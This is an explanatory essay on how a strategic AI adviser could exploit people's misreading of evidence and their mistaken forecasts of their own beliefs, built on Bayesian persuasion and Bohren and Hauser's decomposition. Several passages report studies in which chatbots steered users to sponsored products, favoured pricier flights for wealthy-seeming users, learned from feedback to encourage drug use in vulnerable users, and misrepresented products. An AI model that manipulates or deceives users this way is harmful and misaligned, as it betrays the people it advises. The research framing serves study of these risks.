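# How a strategic AI could exploit the ways people misinterpret evidence

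## Evidence, beliefs and an adviser with its own aims

People now ask AI systems what to buy, which treatment to consider and whether a news story is true. In answering, an AI system acts as an adviser, choosing which evidence, explanation or offer a person sees. Economists and psychologists have documented many mistakes in how people use evidence, and behavioural economists sort them into two kinds. A person can misread evidence when it arrives, or wrongly predict beforehand what it will lead her to believe. An adviser whose aims differ from hers could exploit either mistake, but would need a different method for each.

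AI assistants already give this sort of advice in a commercial setting. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (2026) reports that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, including to compare options and make decisions, and that over 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns there. OpenAI says that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a Newsroom America story. Users cannot easily check a promise like that about any assistant. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that people in long interactions with an assistant cannot reliably tell whether its responses serve them or the developer's interest in keeping them engaged, since each answer can look helpful on its own. Anyone checking such a promise needs a clear account of what it would mean for an adviser to exploit someone's mistakes,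 starting with what it means to handle evidence correctly.

### Bayes' rule

A shopper is looking at a gadget, and she knows that a quarter of such gadgets are good and the rest are bad. Her prior, the probability she gives to "good" before seeing any other evidence, is therefore 0.25. Then she reads a review. The review is a signal, meaning evidence whose probability depends on the true state of the world. Suppose reviewers praise 80% of good gadgets and 20% of bad ones.

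Out of 100 gadgets, 25 are good and reviewers praise 20 of those. The other 75 are bad and reviewers praise 15 of those. That makes 35 gadgets with praise, of which 20 are good, so after a favourable review the shopper should put the chance of a good gadget at 20/35, or about 57%. This is her posterior. The same count for unfavourable reviews gives 5 good gadgets out of 65, or about 7.7%. Bayes' rule is the general form of this count:

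P(good | signal) = P(signal | good) × P(good) / P(signal)

The two posteriors, weighted by how often each arises, average to the prior, since 0.35 × 57.1% + 0.65 × 7.7% = 25%. This holds for any set of signals. Multiplying a posterior by the chance of its signal gives the probability that the gadget is good *and* that signal arrives. Adding these up over all the signals gives the probability that the gadget is good, which is the prior. So a person who updates correctly can expect evidence to change her belief, but the changes she expects average to zero.

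### The two biases

Now suppose the gadget costs 60 dollars and is worth 100 dollars to the shopper if it is good and nothing if it is bad. If she buys it, she gains 40 dollars or loses 60, so she breaks even on average when the chance that it is good is 60%. After a favourable review the chance is 57%, so she should not buy it.

One shopper reads too much into the good review, comes away 75% sure, and buys. She loses a little under 3 dollars on average each time she does this. Her error is in her updating rule, which determines the posterior she reaches after each possible signal. The gap between her rule and correct Bayesian updating is an interpretation bias. Hers is called overreaction because her belief moves too far. Someone whose belief barely moved after reading the review would also have an interpretation bias, called underreaction.

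A second shopper interprets reviews correctly but overestimates how much a research service can tell her. The service offers to investigate the gadget for 8 dollars, and she assumes its report will settle whether the gadget is good. If it did, she would buy only the good quarter of gadgets, for an average gain of 10 dollars, so 8 dollars looks like a fair price. But the service is exactly as reliable as the reviewers. Even its most favourable report would make her only 57% confident that the gadget is good, and she needs 60% to buy. She therefore spends 8 dollars on information that could not have changed her decision.

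Her error was in her belief forecast, the probabilities she assigned in advance to her possible posteriors. She expected to become certain, with a 25% chance of "certainly good" and a 75% chance of "certainly bad". In fact, she had a 35% chance of ending with a posterior of 57% for "good" and a 65% chance of ending with one of 7.7%. Both the forecast and the actual distribution average to her prior of 25%, so checking her forecast against her prior would not have revealed the forecast bias.

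Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, give both ideas precise definitions. They call interpretation bias "retrospective", because it appears after the signal arrives, and forecast bias "prospective", because it appears before. In their definition a forecast counts as biased when it differs from the posteriors that the person's *own* updating rule will produce. Someone who overreacts to reviews, and knows it, can therefore have an accurate forecast of her own overreaction. The two biases also bear on different decisions. What to buy after reading the review depends on the updating rule. Whether to pay for information, or to start a project before learning how good it is, depends on the forecast. (Bohren and Hauser also prove that a compatible rule and forecast together determine a single mistaken model of how signals arise.)

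### What makes an adviser strategic

An adviser is strategic if its choices respond to a person's errors in ways that serve its objective. A billboard isn't strategic because everyone who drives past sees the same one. An adviser that shows glowing reviews to people who overreact to them, and sells research reports to people who overrate research, would be strategic if it earned more that way. This definition concerns behaviour and doesn't require conscious intent. The objective can come from several sources.

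A designer can write an AI's objective into its instructions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one. With a chatbot that listed them first but wasn't told to persuade, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people towards the sponsored books, 61.2% picked one, and fewer than one in four of those people reported noticing any steering. The chat interface was the same in both chatbot conditions, so the increase from 26.8% came from the instruction. It is harder to tell whether the chatbot exploited people's errors, because a choice alone doesn't show which mistake, if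 any, led to it.

A company can also give a model a commercial objective by suggesting it rather than requiring it. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models recommend flights for a company that earns commission from certain airlines. The system prompt, which is the text a company gives a model before users talk to it, suggested favouring those airlines but did not require it. Eighteen of the models recommended a sponsored flight at nearly twice the price in more than half of trials. The rate ranged widely between models, with Grok 4.1 Fast at 83% and Claude 4.5 Opus at 28%. On average, the models recommended the more expensive flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off, compared with 49% for those who did not. The models were responding to apparent wealth rather than to an error in how users interpret evidence, and this result falls short of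 strategic behaviour in the sense above.

The third source is training on approval, where developers adjust a model towards whatever earns good ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model on ratings from simulated users. In a setting that resembled therapy, most of these users rewarded sound advice, but a small minority rewarded encouragement of harmful habits such as drug use. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage the harmful habit in them while behaving properly with everyone else, although nobody had instructed it to target anyone. This comes closest to the definition, because the model's behaviour depended on a weakness in the user and earned it higher ratings. The weakness was easy to spot, however, because the researchers had the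 vulnerable users' profiles written to imply that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The experiment does not show how often real users reveal a weakness this clearly.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a milder effect in two small models trained on the sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. After one form of this training, a Llama model won about 56% of head-to-head comparisons with its untrained version, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The rise was small, but it happened even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

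### Persuading a shopper who makes no mistakes

We can't tell how much of a self-interested adviser's success comes from a person's mistakes without knowing how much the adviser could achieve against someone with neither bias. The standard model for this is Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses it to build a benchmark for language models. In its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute asks what information AI models will choose to reveal as they become more strategic, and how sensitive the Kamenica-Gentzkow model is to bounded rationality and errors.

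In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the investigation always uncovered the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can raise this to 60% by choosing which tests to run, while honestly reporting every result. This works even though the judge knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

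The shopper's case works the same way. A quarter of products are good, and she buys only if the chance of a good one is at least 0.6. The adviser earns a commission on every sale, whatever the quality. It picks a disclosure policy, a rule for which message to send in each state of the world, and the shopper knows the rule. Suppose the adviser recommends every good product and also some fraction of the bad ones. As that fraction rises, this is what happens:

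| Share of bad products recommended | Chance of "good" after a recommendation | Products sold | Shopper's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (full disclosure) | 100% | 25% | 10 dollars |
| 10% | 76.9% | 32.5% | 5.50 dollars |
| 22.2% | 60% | 41.7% | 0 |
| 30% | 52.6% | 0% | 0 |
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0 |

Each bad product the adviser recommends makes its recommendations weaker evidence of quality. Sales rise until a recommendation leaves the shopper believing there is exactly a 0.6 probability that the product is good. At that point she is indifferent, and the model assumes she buys. If the adviser recommends any more bad products, sales collapse. The best policy for the adviser therefore recommends two in nine of the bad products and sells 0.25/0.6, or 41.7%, of all products. The adviser doesn't have to lie about this policy. The shopper knows that two in five recommended products are bad,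 and buying is still no worse for her than not buying.

No policy can get the shopper to buy more than 41.7% of the time, because under Bayes' rule her average posterior must equal her prior of 0.25. Her posterior is at least 0.6 when she buys and at least zero when she does not, so her average posterior is at least 0.6 times the share of occasions on which she buys. That share therefore cannot exceed 0.25/0.6. To reach the limit, the adviser must leave her certain that a product is bad whenever she declines it, and only just willing to buy, with a posterior of exactly 0.6, whenever she buys.

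Kamenica and Gentzkow turn this into a general method. The first step is to plot the adviser's payoff against the shopper's belief. In this case, the payoff is zero for beliefs below 0.6 and one from 0.6 up. The second step is to draw the lowest concave curve that never goes below the plot. This curve rises in a straight line from the origin to the corner at 0.6, then stays flat. Its height at the shopper's prior is the highest expected payoff the adviser can get. At a prior of 0.6 or above, the curve and the plot coincide, and the adviser does best to disclose nothing, because the shopper already buys and evidence could only dissuade her.

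The last column of the table shows that under the adviser's best policy, the shopper gains nothing on average, just as she would with no adviser. Full disclosure would have been worth 10 dollars to her. But she made no mistake, so this is not exploitation in the narrower sense, where the adviser adapts to a person's bias, gains by doing so, and leaves the person worse off than if it had ignored the bias.

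All of this assumes that the adviser commits to a policy in advance, that the shopper sees the policy, and that the adviser then sends whatever message it prescribes. Without commitment, an adviser who saw a bad product would always earn more by recommending it. A shopper who expected this would ignore recommendations, so her belief would stay at 0.25 and nothing would sell. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an adviser with commitment does at least as well as it would in any other communication game, so 41.7% is also a ceiling for advisers who cannot commit, as long as the shopper reasons correctly. How well the commitment assumption fits an AI adviser is a separate question. A biased shopper also changes the result, though not always in the adviser's favour. De Clippel and Zhang (2020) point out in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that the hardest person to persuade is one who never updates.

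### An order of work

The unbiased shopper is the baseline for judging an AI adviser. The first step is to specify the two biases separately and measure each in people, by asking what they expect to believe before the evidence arrives and what they believe afterwards. Those measurements make it possible to calculate what an adviser could gain from each bias. A calculated gain is not evidence that any AI system has taken it, so the next step is to examine what AI systems have done in experiments and in use. An auditor can then test a particular adviser by holding the evidence fixed, varying the person's bias and checking whether the advice changes. Choosing corrections comes last because they depend on which bias is at work. Teaching the first shopper to discount good reviews would not help the second, who needed to know before she paid that no report from the service could have changed her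 mind.

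## Separating misread evidence from mistaken forecasts

Bohren and Hauser consider a person who receives a signal about an uncertain question, such as whether a product is good. Her updating rule, h, takes her prior and a signal s and returns her posterior, h(s). Her belief forecast, f, assigns a probability f(x) to each possible posterior x. They compare f with the accurate forecast, which is how often her own rule would produce each posterior from signals drawn from their true distribution.

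Economists often describe the same person instead as applying Bayes' rule faultlessly to a misspecified model, a wrong account of how signals arise. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) gives the example of a teacher who judges the effects of praise and criticism without understanding regression to the mean. Whatever the teacher says, students who have just done unusually well tend to do worse next time, and those who have done unusually badly tend to do better, so praise seems to hurt and criticism seems to help. The teacher's reasoning would be fine if performance worked the way the teacher thinks it does. Esponda and Pouzo (2026) treat such people as doing the best they can within a limited set of accounts of the world.

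A misspecified model determines both the updating rule h and the forecast f. Suppose an engineer tests new technologies. Results are distributed around +1 for good ones and −1 for bad ones, with a variance of 1, but she believes the variance is 2. Because she thinks the test is noisier than it is, she changes her belief too little after any result. The same mistake makes her underestimate, before the test, how much she could learn from it. Bohren and Hauser's main theorem goes in the other direction, from a given rule and forecast to the model behind them.

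### The decomposition theorem

The theorem assumes that no signal ever rules out a state completely. A single model then produces both the rule and the forecast exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The forecast averages to the prior. Bohren and Hauser call such a forecast "plausible".
2. The posteriors she thinks possible are the ones her rule actually produces, so that she never reaches a belief she had given no chance at all. They call this "no unexpected beliefs".

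The probabilities in her forecast can still be badly wrong. When both conditions hold, this formula gives the model:

believed P(s | state i) = hᵢ(s) × f(h(s)) / pᵢ

Here pᵢ is her prior for state i, and hᵢ(s) is the probability she gives to state i after seeing s. If each signal leads to a different posterior, then f(h(s)) is how often she expects to see s. Multiplying by hᵢ(s) gives the probability she assigns to both seeing s and the state being i. Dividing that by pᵢ gives the probability of s given state i. The formula uses Bayes' rule in reverse to find the signal probabilities that would justify her beliefs.

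The formula also shows why the theorem needs both conditions. The believed probabilities in each state must add up to one. Adding hᵢ(s) × f(h(s)) over all signals gives her average expected posterior, and dividing that by pᵢ gives one only if the average equals the prior. Surprises must be ruled out because if she reaches a posterior she gave no chance, the formula assigns its signal zero probability in every state, and Bayes' rule can't update on such a signal.

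The model is only "essentially" unique because two signals may lead her to the same posterior. The forecast doesn't determine how she divides the probability between them, but the division doesn't affect her beliefs or choices.

The second shopper, who expected a research report to settle whether a gadget was good, fails the surprise condition. She had allowed for posteriors of 0% and 100%, but the report could only leave her at 57% or 7.7%. Her forecast was still wrong, though no single model could have produced both that forecast and her correct reading of the report.

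With two states and two possible posteriors, under the theorem, the prior and the posteriors fully determine the forecast. If the prior is 25% and the posteriors are 57% and 7.7%, the only weights that average them to 25% are the true frequencies, 35% and 65%. Suppose the first shopper, who comes away from praise 75% sure, reads unfavourable reviews correctly. For her posteriors to average to 25%, she must expect praise about 26% of the time, although it really comes 35% of the time, so her misreading forces her forecast to be biased too. Separating the two biases properly requires at least three signals.

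### One misreading, two forecasts

Suppose half of all products are good, and an adviser sends a high, empty or low signal about each one. The shopper then believes the product is good with probability 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, respectively. Let w be the probability she assigns to getting an empty signal. Her beliefs after the signal must average to 0.5, so she must expect the high and low signals with probability (1 − w)/2 each. By Bayes' rule, she believes a good product gets a high signal with probability 0.9 × (1 − w)/2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9(1 − w), an empty signal with probability w, and a low signal with probability 0.1(1 − w). For a bad product, the probabilities of the high and low signals are swapped.

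With w = 0.1, she thinks a good product brings a high signal 81% of the time, an empty one 10% and a low one 9%. With w = 0.8, the figures are 18%, 80% and 2%. In both cases she thinks a high signal is nine times as likely from a good product as from a bad one, so she interprets it the same way. Someone who recorded only her beliefs after each signal could not tell which of the two forecasts she had made.

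The two forecasts imply very different values for the adviser's advice. Suppose the person being advised wins 100 dollars if she correctly guesses whether a product is good. Without advice, she expects to win 50 dollars on average. With w = 0.1, she expects 86 dollars with advice, so she would pay up to 36 dollars for it. With w = 0.8, she expects 58 dollars with advice and would pay up to 8 dollars.

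The advice's true value depends on the true signal probabilities. Suppose a good product produces a high signal 35% of the time, an empty one 50% and a low one 15%, with high and low reversed for a bad product. The correct posteriors are then 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so she overreacts whatever her value of w. With these probabilities, the advice is worth 10 dollars. If w is 0.1, she would pay more than 30 dollars for it. If w is 0.8, she would turn it down at 9 dollars, even though she trusts each high or low signal far too much.

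A forecast also matters when someone has to work out what other people have seen. Bohren and Hauser show this for confirmation bias, in which a person misreads evidence against her current view. Someone learning alone from a long series of signals can become certain of the wrong state if the bias is severe enough, whatever her forecast. But when people also watch what others do, they have to infer the evidence that led to it. Each person sometimes misreads a contrary signal as uninformative. If people expect an uninformative signal with a probability of only 0.01, frequent misreading can lead the group to settle on the wrong answer, whereas if they expect it with a probability of 0.5, the group's beliefs can cycle without ever settling.

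### Common updating rules

Much of the research on misreading uses a handful of formulas for h. Each has a parameter α that controls the strength of the bias, and α = 1 gives correct updating. In the table, p is the prior for "good", O is the prior odds p/(1 − p), and B is the correct posterior. L is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal if the product is good divided by its probability if the product is bad. The last two columns use the earlier gadget example, with a prior of 25%, α = 1/2, and L = 4 for praise and 1/4 for criticism.

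| Rule | Formula | After praise | After criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct updating | posterior odds = O × L | 57.1% | 7.7% |
| Linear underreaction | h = αB + (1 − α)p | 41.1% | 16.3% |
| Geometric underreaction | posterior odds = O × L^α | 40.0% | 14.3% |
| Base-rate neglect | posterior odds = O^α × L | 69.8% | 12.6% |
| Partisan bias, on the posterior | h = B^α | 75.6% | 27.7% |
| Partisan bias, on the signal | posterior odds = O × z^α/(1 − z^α), where z = L/(1 + L) | 73.8% | 21.2% |
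| Cognitive noise | h = αB + (1 − α)d, with default d = 50% | 53.6% | 28.8% |

The linear and geometric rules give overreaction when α is above 1. The linear rule needs care in that range, because α = 1.5 would make the posterior after criticism slightly negative. The engineer who thought her test had twice its true variance follows the geometric rule with α = 1/2. Partisan bias slants beliefs towards "good" when α is below 1 and towards "bad" when α is above 1. With cognitive noise, a person blends the correct answer with some default, usually an even chance.

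The shopper needs to be 60% sure before she buys, so praise would now lead her to buy the gadget if she neglected base rates or had either form of partisan bias, though the reason would differ in each case. If she neglects base rates, favourable evidence can even make her less confident. Suppose she is 90% sure that a product is good and then reads a mildly favourable review, one and a half times as likely for a good product as for a bad one. Bayes' rule would take her to 93%. With α at one half, she drops to 82%, because the review prompted her to discount what she already knew. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, call this the moderation effect.

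They also show that the bias depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. Suppose she thinks a product is equally likely to be good or bad, then receives an uninformative signal. Her estimate that it is good stays at 50%. If she had instead divided the possibilities into "good", "bad but repairable" and "bad and beyond repair", with priors of 50%, 25% and 25%, the same formula would lower her estimate for "good" to 41%.

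Two other rules don't fit neatly into the table. In Rabin and Schrag's 1999 model of confirmation bias, a person misreads a signal against her current belief as supporting it with a fixed probability, and otherwise reads it correctly. Under complexity reduction, she sorts many signals into a few groups and forms the same posterior after any signal in a group.

*Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that when someone starts with the wrong model, some non-Bayesian updating can outperform Bayes' rule. Knowing which updating rule she uses therefore isn't enough to establish that she makes worse judgements than she would by following Bayes' rule with the same model.

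### Three benchmark people

Bohren and Hauser isolate the effect of each bias by modeling hypothetical people who have one but not the other. They have used the same separation to study loan contracts and the search for new technologies.

The first person misreads evidence but accurately forecasts the beliefs she will reach. Bohren and Hauser call her sophisticated. In the three-signal example, she is the shopper with w = 0.5, since half of the signals really are empty. The term "sophisticated" can mislead, because she knows how often she will end up at 0.9 but, having a single misspecified model, still thinks 0.9 is the correct belief. She would therefore pay up to 20 dollars for advice worth 10.

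The second person is naive. She misreads evidence but expects to read it correctly, so until a signal arrives she makes the same decisions as someone with no bias. Benjamin and colleagues assume that people who neglect base rates are naive in this way, though they note that they had little evidence for this. They consider a person who can keep buying signals until she feels sure enough to act. She expects the next few signals to settle the matter, but each new one makes her discount the earlier ones, so she may never become confident enough. Making the signals cheaper can leave her worse off, because it can lead her to start buying them.

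The third person reads every signal correctly but has a biased forecast of which signals she will see. In the three-signal example, she correctly reaches beliefs of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but she might expect an empty signal only 10% of the time. By the formula, she then believes that a good product produces the three signals with probabilities of 63%, 10% and 27%. Once the signal arrives, she behaves exactly like an unbiased person. Bohren and Hauser cite an experiment by Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann in which people learning from their own past behaviour read it without bias but underestimated how much they would later learn.

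Not every misreading can go with each kind of forecast, at least if one model with a correct prior has to produce both:

| Way of misreading | Accurate forecast of own beliefs | Expects to read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Linear under- or overreaction | Yes | No |
| Geometric under- or overreaction | Not in general | Yes |
| Partisan bias, either form | No | Yes |
| Confirmation bias (Rabin and Schrag) | No | Yes |
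| Base-rate neglect | No | Yes |
| Cognitive noise | Only if the default equals the prior | No |
| Complexity reduction | Yes | No |

The middle column depends on whether the forecast posteriors average to the prior, which is the theorem's first condition. Correct posteriors average to the prior, so linear blends of the correct posterior and the prior do too, and an accurate forecast of these blends meets the condition. Partisan bias raises every posterior above its correct value, or lowers every one, so an accurate forecast of the biased posteriors can't meet it. Posteriors under the geometric rule usually don't average to the prior either, though they can when the prior is even and the signals are symmetric.

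The last column depends on whether the person is ever surprised by her own beliefs. Suppose signals can be strong enough to justify any belief between 0 and 1. A linear underreactor with an even prior and α = 1/2 always stays between 0.25 and 0.75. If she expected to read the signals correctly, she would expect beliefs she could never reach. A geometric underreactor can reach any belief given strong enough evidence, so she gets no such surprise. The "yes" entries in this column assume a rich supply of signals. With only three signals, a shopper who expects to reach 0.7 but reaches 0.9 has already broken the second condition.

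For the third person, the conditions apply to her forecast. She can expect to hold strong beliefs too often or too rarely, as long as all the beliefs she forecasts average to her prior. No model fits her if she expects only a handful of possible beliefs when the evidence could produce a belief of any value.

### Why an accurate forecast hides a bias

Whether a person can learn from experience that her model is wrong depends on her forecast. In the 2023 version of their paper, Bohren and Hauser call a model introspection-proof if the overall frequency it predicts for every signal matches the true one. Someone with such a model can collect unlimited data without seeing a pattern that would make her doubt it. She also accurately forecasts how often she will hold each belief, because she knows which posterior each signal will lead her to and how often each signal comes.

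If each signal concerns a different product, the shopper with w = 0.5 expects half of the signals to be empty, a quarter high and a quarter low, and that is what she gets. Her only mistake is in what she thinks a high signal implies about quality. To discover it, she would have to check how the products turned out and find that 70% of those with a high signal were good, rather than 90%. A shopper with w = 0.1 could notice her mistake much sooner, because she expects two out of 20 signals to be empty and sees about ten. The shopper in the first example, who expects praise 26% of the time and gets it 35% of the time, could also detect the discrepancy, but she would need more reviews.

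An outside researcher who sees only the signals also can't distinguish someone with an introspection-proof model from a correct Bayesian, so that person passes any test for Bayesian updating that relies on such data. The requirement that a model be introspection-proof is strict, and Bohren and Hauser suggest weaker versions. For instance, a person might check only the average signal and never notice that the spread was wrong, so more biases would escape detection.

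A bias that people don't notice in themselves can work only in certain ways. Bohren and Hauser imagine a manager who interprets test scores in a way that flatters his own ability and who must use the same rule for everyone else. He inflates the scores of people in his own demographic group. His beliefs must still be correct on average, or he would notice the bias, so he marks down people in the other group. This constraint limits the size of his bias but also extends the harm to people who had nothing to do with his self-image.

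Comparing a wrong model with its rivals doesn't always expose it either. Ba, in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, finds that a wrong model can persist against many competitors, including the correct one, even with infinite data. Its persistence depends on how accurately it predicts the outcomes people observe in the long run and how concentrated their prior is. Simple wrong models with entrenched priors can be more durable than complicated correct ones.

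### Where the decomposition stops

If a person's belief moves in the same direction whatever she sees, no misspecified model with a correct prior can explain how she misreads the evidence. In the table of updating rules, the shopper starts with a prior of 25%. Partisan bias on the posterior moves her to 75.6% or 27.7%, and cognitive noise moves her to 53.6% or 28.8%, so even criticism makes her more confident that the gadget is good. No forecast can make either pair of posteriors average to 25%, so the theorem's first condition fails. Base-rate neglect can instead lower a person's belief whatever she sees. The person who went from 90% to 82% after a mildly favourable review would have gone to 67% after an equally mild unfavourable one.

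Allowing for a wrong prior sometimes solves the problem. If the person who neglects base rates behaves as though her prior were 75%, a model exists, because 75% lies between 67% and 82%. But allowing for a wrong prior also links the biases. With a correct prior, a person can read evidence optimistically and still have a sober forecast. If her prior is too optimistic, her forecast has to average to that prior, so she is also too optimistic about what she will come to believe. Anyone who measures a forecast needs to ask for the prior as well, because an error in the forecast may come from the prior.

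People outside these limits still have updating rules and forecasts, and both can be wrong. But no single model would account for both their rules and their forecasts.

Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond separated "retrospective" from "prospective" reasoning in 2016, before Bohren and Hauser used the terms, but their distinction concerns how people group several signals. Suppose someone takes less from 100 reviews read as a batch than from the same 100 read one at a time. If she expects to read them as a batch but then reads them one at a time, her beliefs will not develop as she expected, and she may abandon her original plan. Bohren and Hauser's distinction applies to one signal, or to a fixed group of signals. A person can have both of the biases they describe and still stick to her plans. She becomes inconsistent over time if her model changes as her beliefs change and she fails to foresee it.

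## Measuring the two biases in people

To measure how someone reads evidence, a researcher has to know the correct reading. Researchers usually use an artificial task, dating from the 1960s, with two bags of coloured balls. One bag holds 70 red balls and 30 blue, the other 30 red and 70 blue, and the participant knows how likely each bag is to be chosen. She sees one ball drawn from the chosen bag and says how likely it is to have come from each bag. The difference between her answer and the correct one, given by Bayes' rule, is her interpretation bias for that signal.

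A participant also needs a reason to report what she really thinks. *Learning about One's Self* (Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann, 2019) used a common payment scheme with a prize of 3 euros. The participant states a probability for some event, and a computer then draws a number between 0 and 100. If the number is higher than her stated probability, she gets a lottery ticket with that percentage chance of winning. Otherwise she wins if the event happens. Suppose she thinks the event is 60% likely but says 80%. If the computer draws 70, she has a 60% chance of the prize. If she had said 60%, she would have had a 70% chance. Understating can lower her chance in the same way, so she can never do better than by reporting what she believes.

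The way an experiment pays participants can create the bias it is meant to measure. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) avoided one popular payment rule because in earlier experiments it had made people's reports more cautious, which a researcher could mistake for underreaction. Instead, they paid participants $10 if a randomly chosen answer was within 3% of the Bayesian one. This rule is easier to understand, but it works only when the researcher knows the right answer.

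### The Grether regression

A single gap between two percentages doesn't show where the person went wrong. The standard tool for this is a regression that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. It takes Bayes' rule in logarithms and lets the person give the wrong weight to either ingredient:

log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds

A person updates correctly when c = 1 and d = 1. She underreacts to the signal if c is below 1, and she neglects the base rate if d is below 1.

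Take the gadget again, with a prior of 25% and praise that is four times as likely for a good gadget as for a bad one. A participant reads a favourable review and reports 70%, where the correct answer is 57%. In natural logarithms her posterior odds are 0.85, the likelihood ratio is 1.39 and the prior odds are −1.10, so:

0.85 = 1.39c − 1.10d

If she uses her prior correctly, c is 1.40 and she has overreacted to the review. If she reads the review correctly, d is 0.49 and she has neglected the base rate. Her answer is consistent with both explanations, and with a line of combinations between them. A second answer, after an unfavourable review, would distinguish them, because an overreactor would report 4.5% and a base-rate neglecter 12.7%. Real answers are noisy, so researchers collect many of them, with different priors and signal accuracies, and estimate c and d together.

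With an even prior, the log prior odds are zero, so d drops out and the experiment can't detect base-rate neglect. With uneven priors, a researcher who ignores d gets c wrong. Benjamin and colleagues argue that people in the data Griffin and Tversky published in 1992 underweighted both the prior and the signal. When the prior and the signal point in opposite directions, as with praise for a gadget that is probably bad, ignoring base-rate neglect can make people seem to overweight signals that they actually underweight. When the two agree, it makes the underweighting look larger than it is.

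Sometimes a researcher can measure d without knowing how strong the evidence is. In a 1973 experiment, which Benjamin and colleagues recount, Kahneman and Tversky gave people a description of a man called Jack and asked whether he was an engineer or a lawyer. They told one group that 30% of the descriptions were of engineers, and the other that 70% were. However informative the description was, the odds on "engineer" should have been about 5.4 times higher in the second group. Averaged over five such descriptions, the first group's answer was 50% and the second's was 55%, so the odds were only 1.2 times higher. That puts d at roughly 0.12, which means these people almost ignored the base rate.

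### Asking what people expect to believe

To measure a forecast, the researcher starts before the signal arrives. She asks for the person's prior and then for the probability that the person will end up with each possible belief, for instance being more than 90% sure that the gadget is good. After the signal, the researcher asks for the person's posterior as before. One posterior can't show that a probability was wrong, so the researcher needs to repeat this with many products or many people and compare the forecasts with the posteriors people report.

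It is harder to pay people in a way that makes them forecast their later beliefs honestly than in a way that makes them report their posteriors honestly. Someone who is paid when her later belief matches her forecast can collect the money by reporting a matching belief, whether or not she holds it. Bohren and Hauser point to Chambers and Lambert (2021) and Karni (2020) for formal methods of eliciting a person's predictions of her own beliefs.

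The most a person will pay for advice can also help a researcher infer her forecast. In the earlier invented example with three signals, the shopper expected an empty signal with probability w and would pay up to 40 × (1 − w) dollars for the advice. If her limit is 12 dollars, w must be 0.7. To make the same inference about a real person, the researcher would also need to know which beliefs she thought possible and how she felt about risk.

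### When people move too little, and when too much

In the bag experiments, people mostly change their beliefs too little. The economist Daniel Benjamin reviewed this work in 2019, covering 500 experimental treatment blocks from 21 papers that used two states and symmetric signals. He called underreaction "by far the dominant direction of bias" and noted that it got worse as signals became more accurate.

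Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) noticed in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that whenever people in those papers saw a single signal, it was at least 60% accurate. They gave 500 participants a similar task with two decks of cards and a much wider range of accuracies. Participants showed the usual underreaction above 60% but overreacted below it, treating very weak signals as if they were twice as strong as they were. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler suggest that people can tell which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they assume a moderate strength. A follow-up that varied the prior found the same pattern, along with modest base-rate neglect.

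The biases might only reflect people doing badly at what amounts to a maths test, so Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chances of winning before and after events in a hypothetical game, without supplying any probabilities. The fans overreacted in the first quarter, when a basket is weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted in the fourth, when a basket that takes the lead is strong evidence. The switch from overreaction to underreaction came in the third quarter.

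They also wanted to test markets, where nobody knows the correct belief, so they used a property of Bayesian updating that can be tested without knowing it. Define movement as the squared change in a belief p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. If someone updates correctly, her movement equals the fall in her uncertainty on average, though not on every occasion. The shopper who reads reviews correctly goes from 25% to 57.1% after praise or 7.7% after criticism, and her average movement and average fall in uncertainty are both 0.056. The shopper who jumps to 75% after praise, but reads criticism correctly, has average movement of 0.107 and an average fall in uncertainty of only 0.076. Excess movement is a sign of overreaction, and a researcher can detect it from a record of beliefs without knowing how accurate the reviews were.

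The market data covered about 260,000 sporting events and roughly 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index. The beliefs implied by option prices moved too much when a contract had months to run and a day's news carried little information. In the last two weeks, they moved only as much as the fall in uncertainty justified, or less. A price isn't one person's belief, and it also reflects traders' attitudes to risk, but it's useful to see the same pattern where people have real money at stake.

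Whether people underreact or overreact also depends on the number of possibilities. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be good, with a 70% chance of rising in any period, or bad, with a 30% chance. After one rise, an investor should raise the estimated chance of another from 50% to 58%. Now add three intermediate types, with chances of 40%, 50% and 60%, and make all five equally likely. After one rise, the estimate should now increase only to 54%. An investor who says 56% both times has underreacted with two types and overreacted with five.

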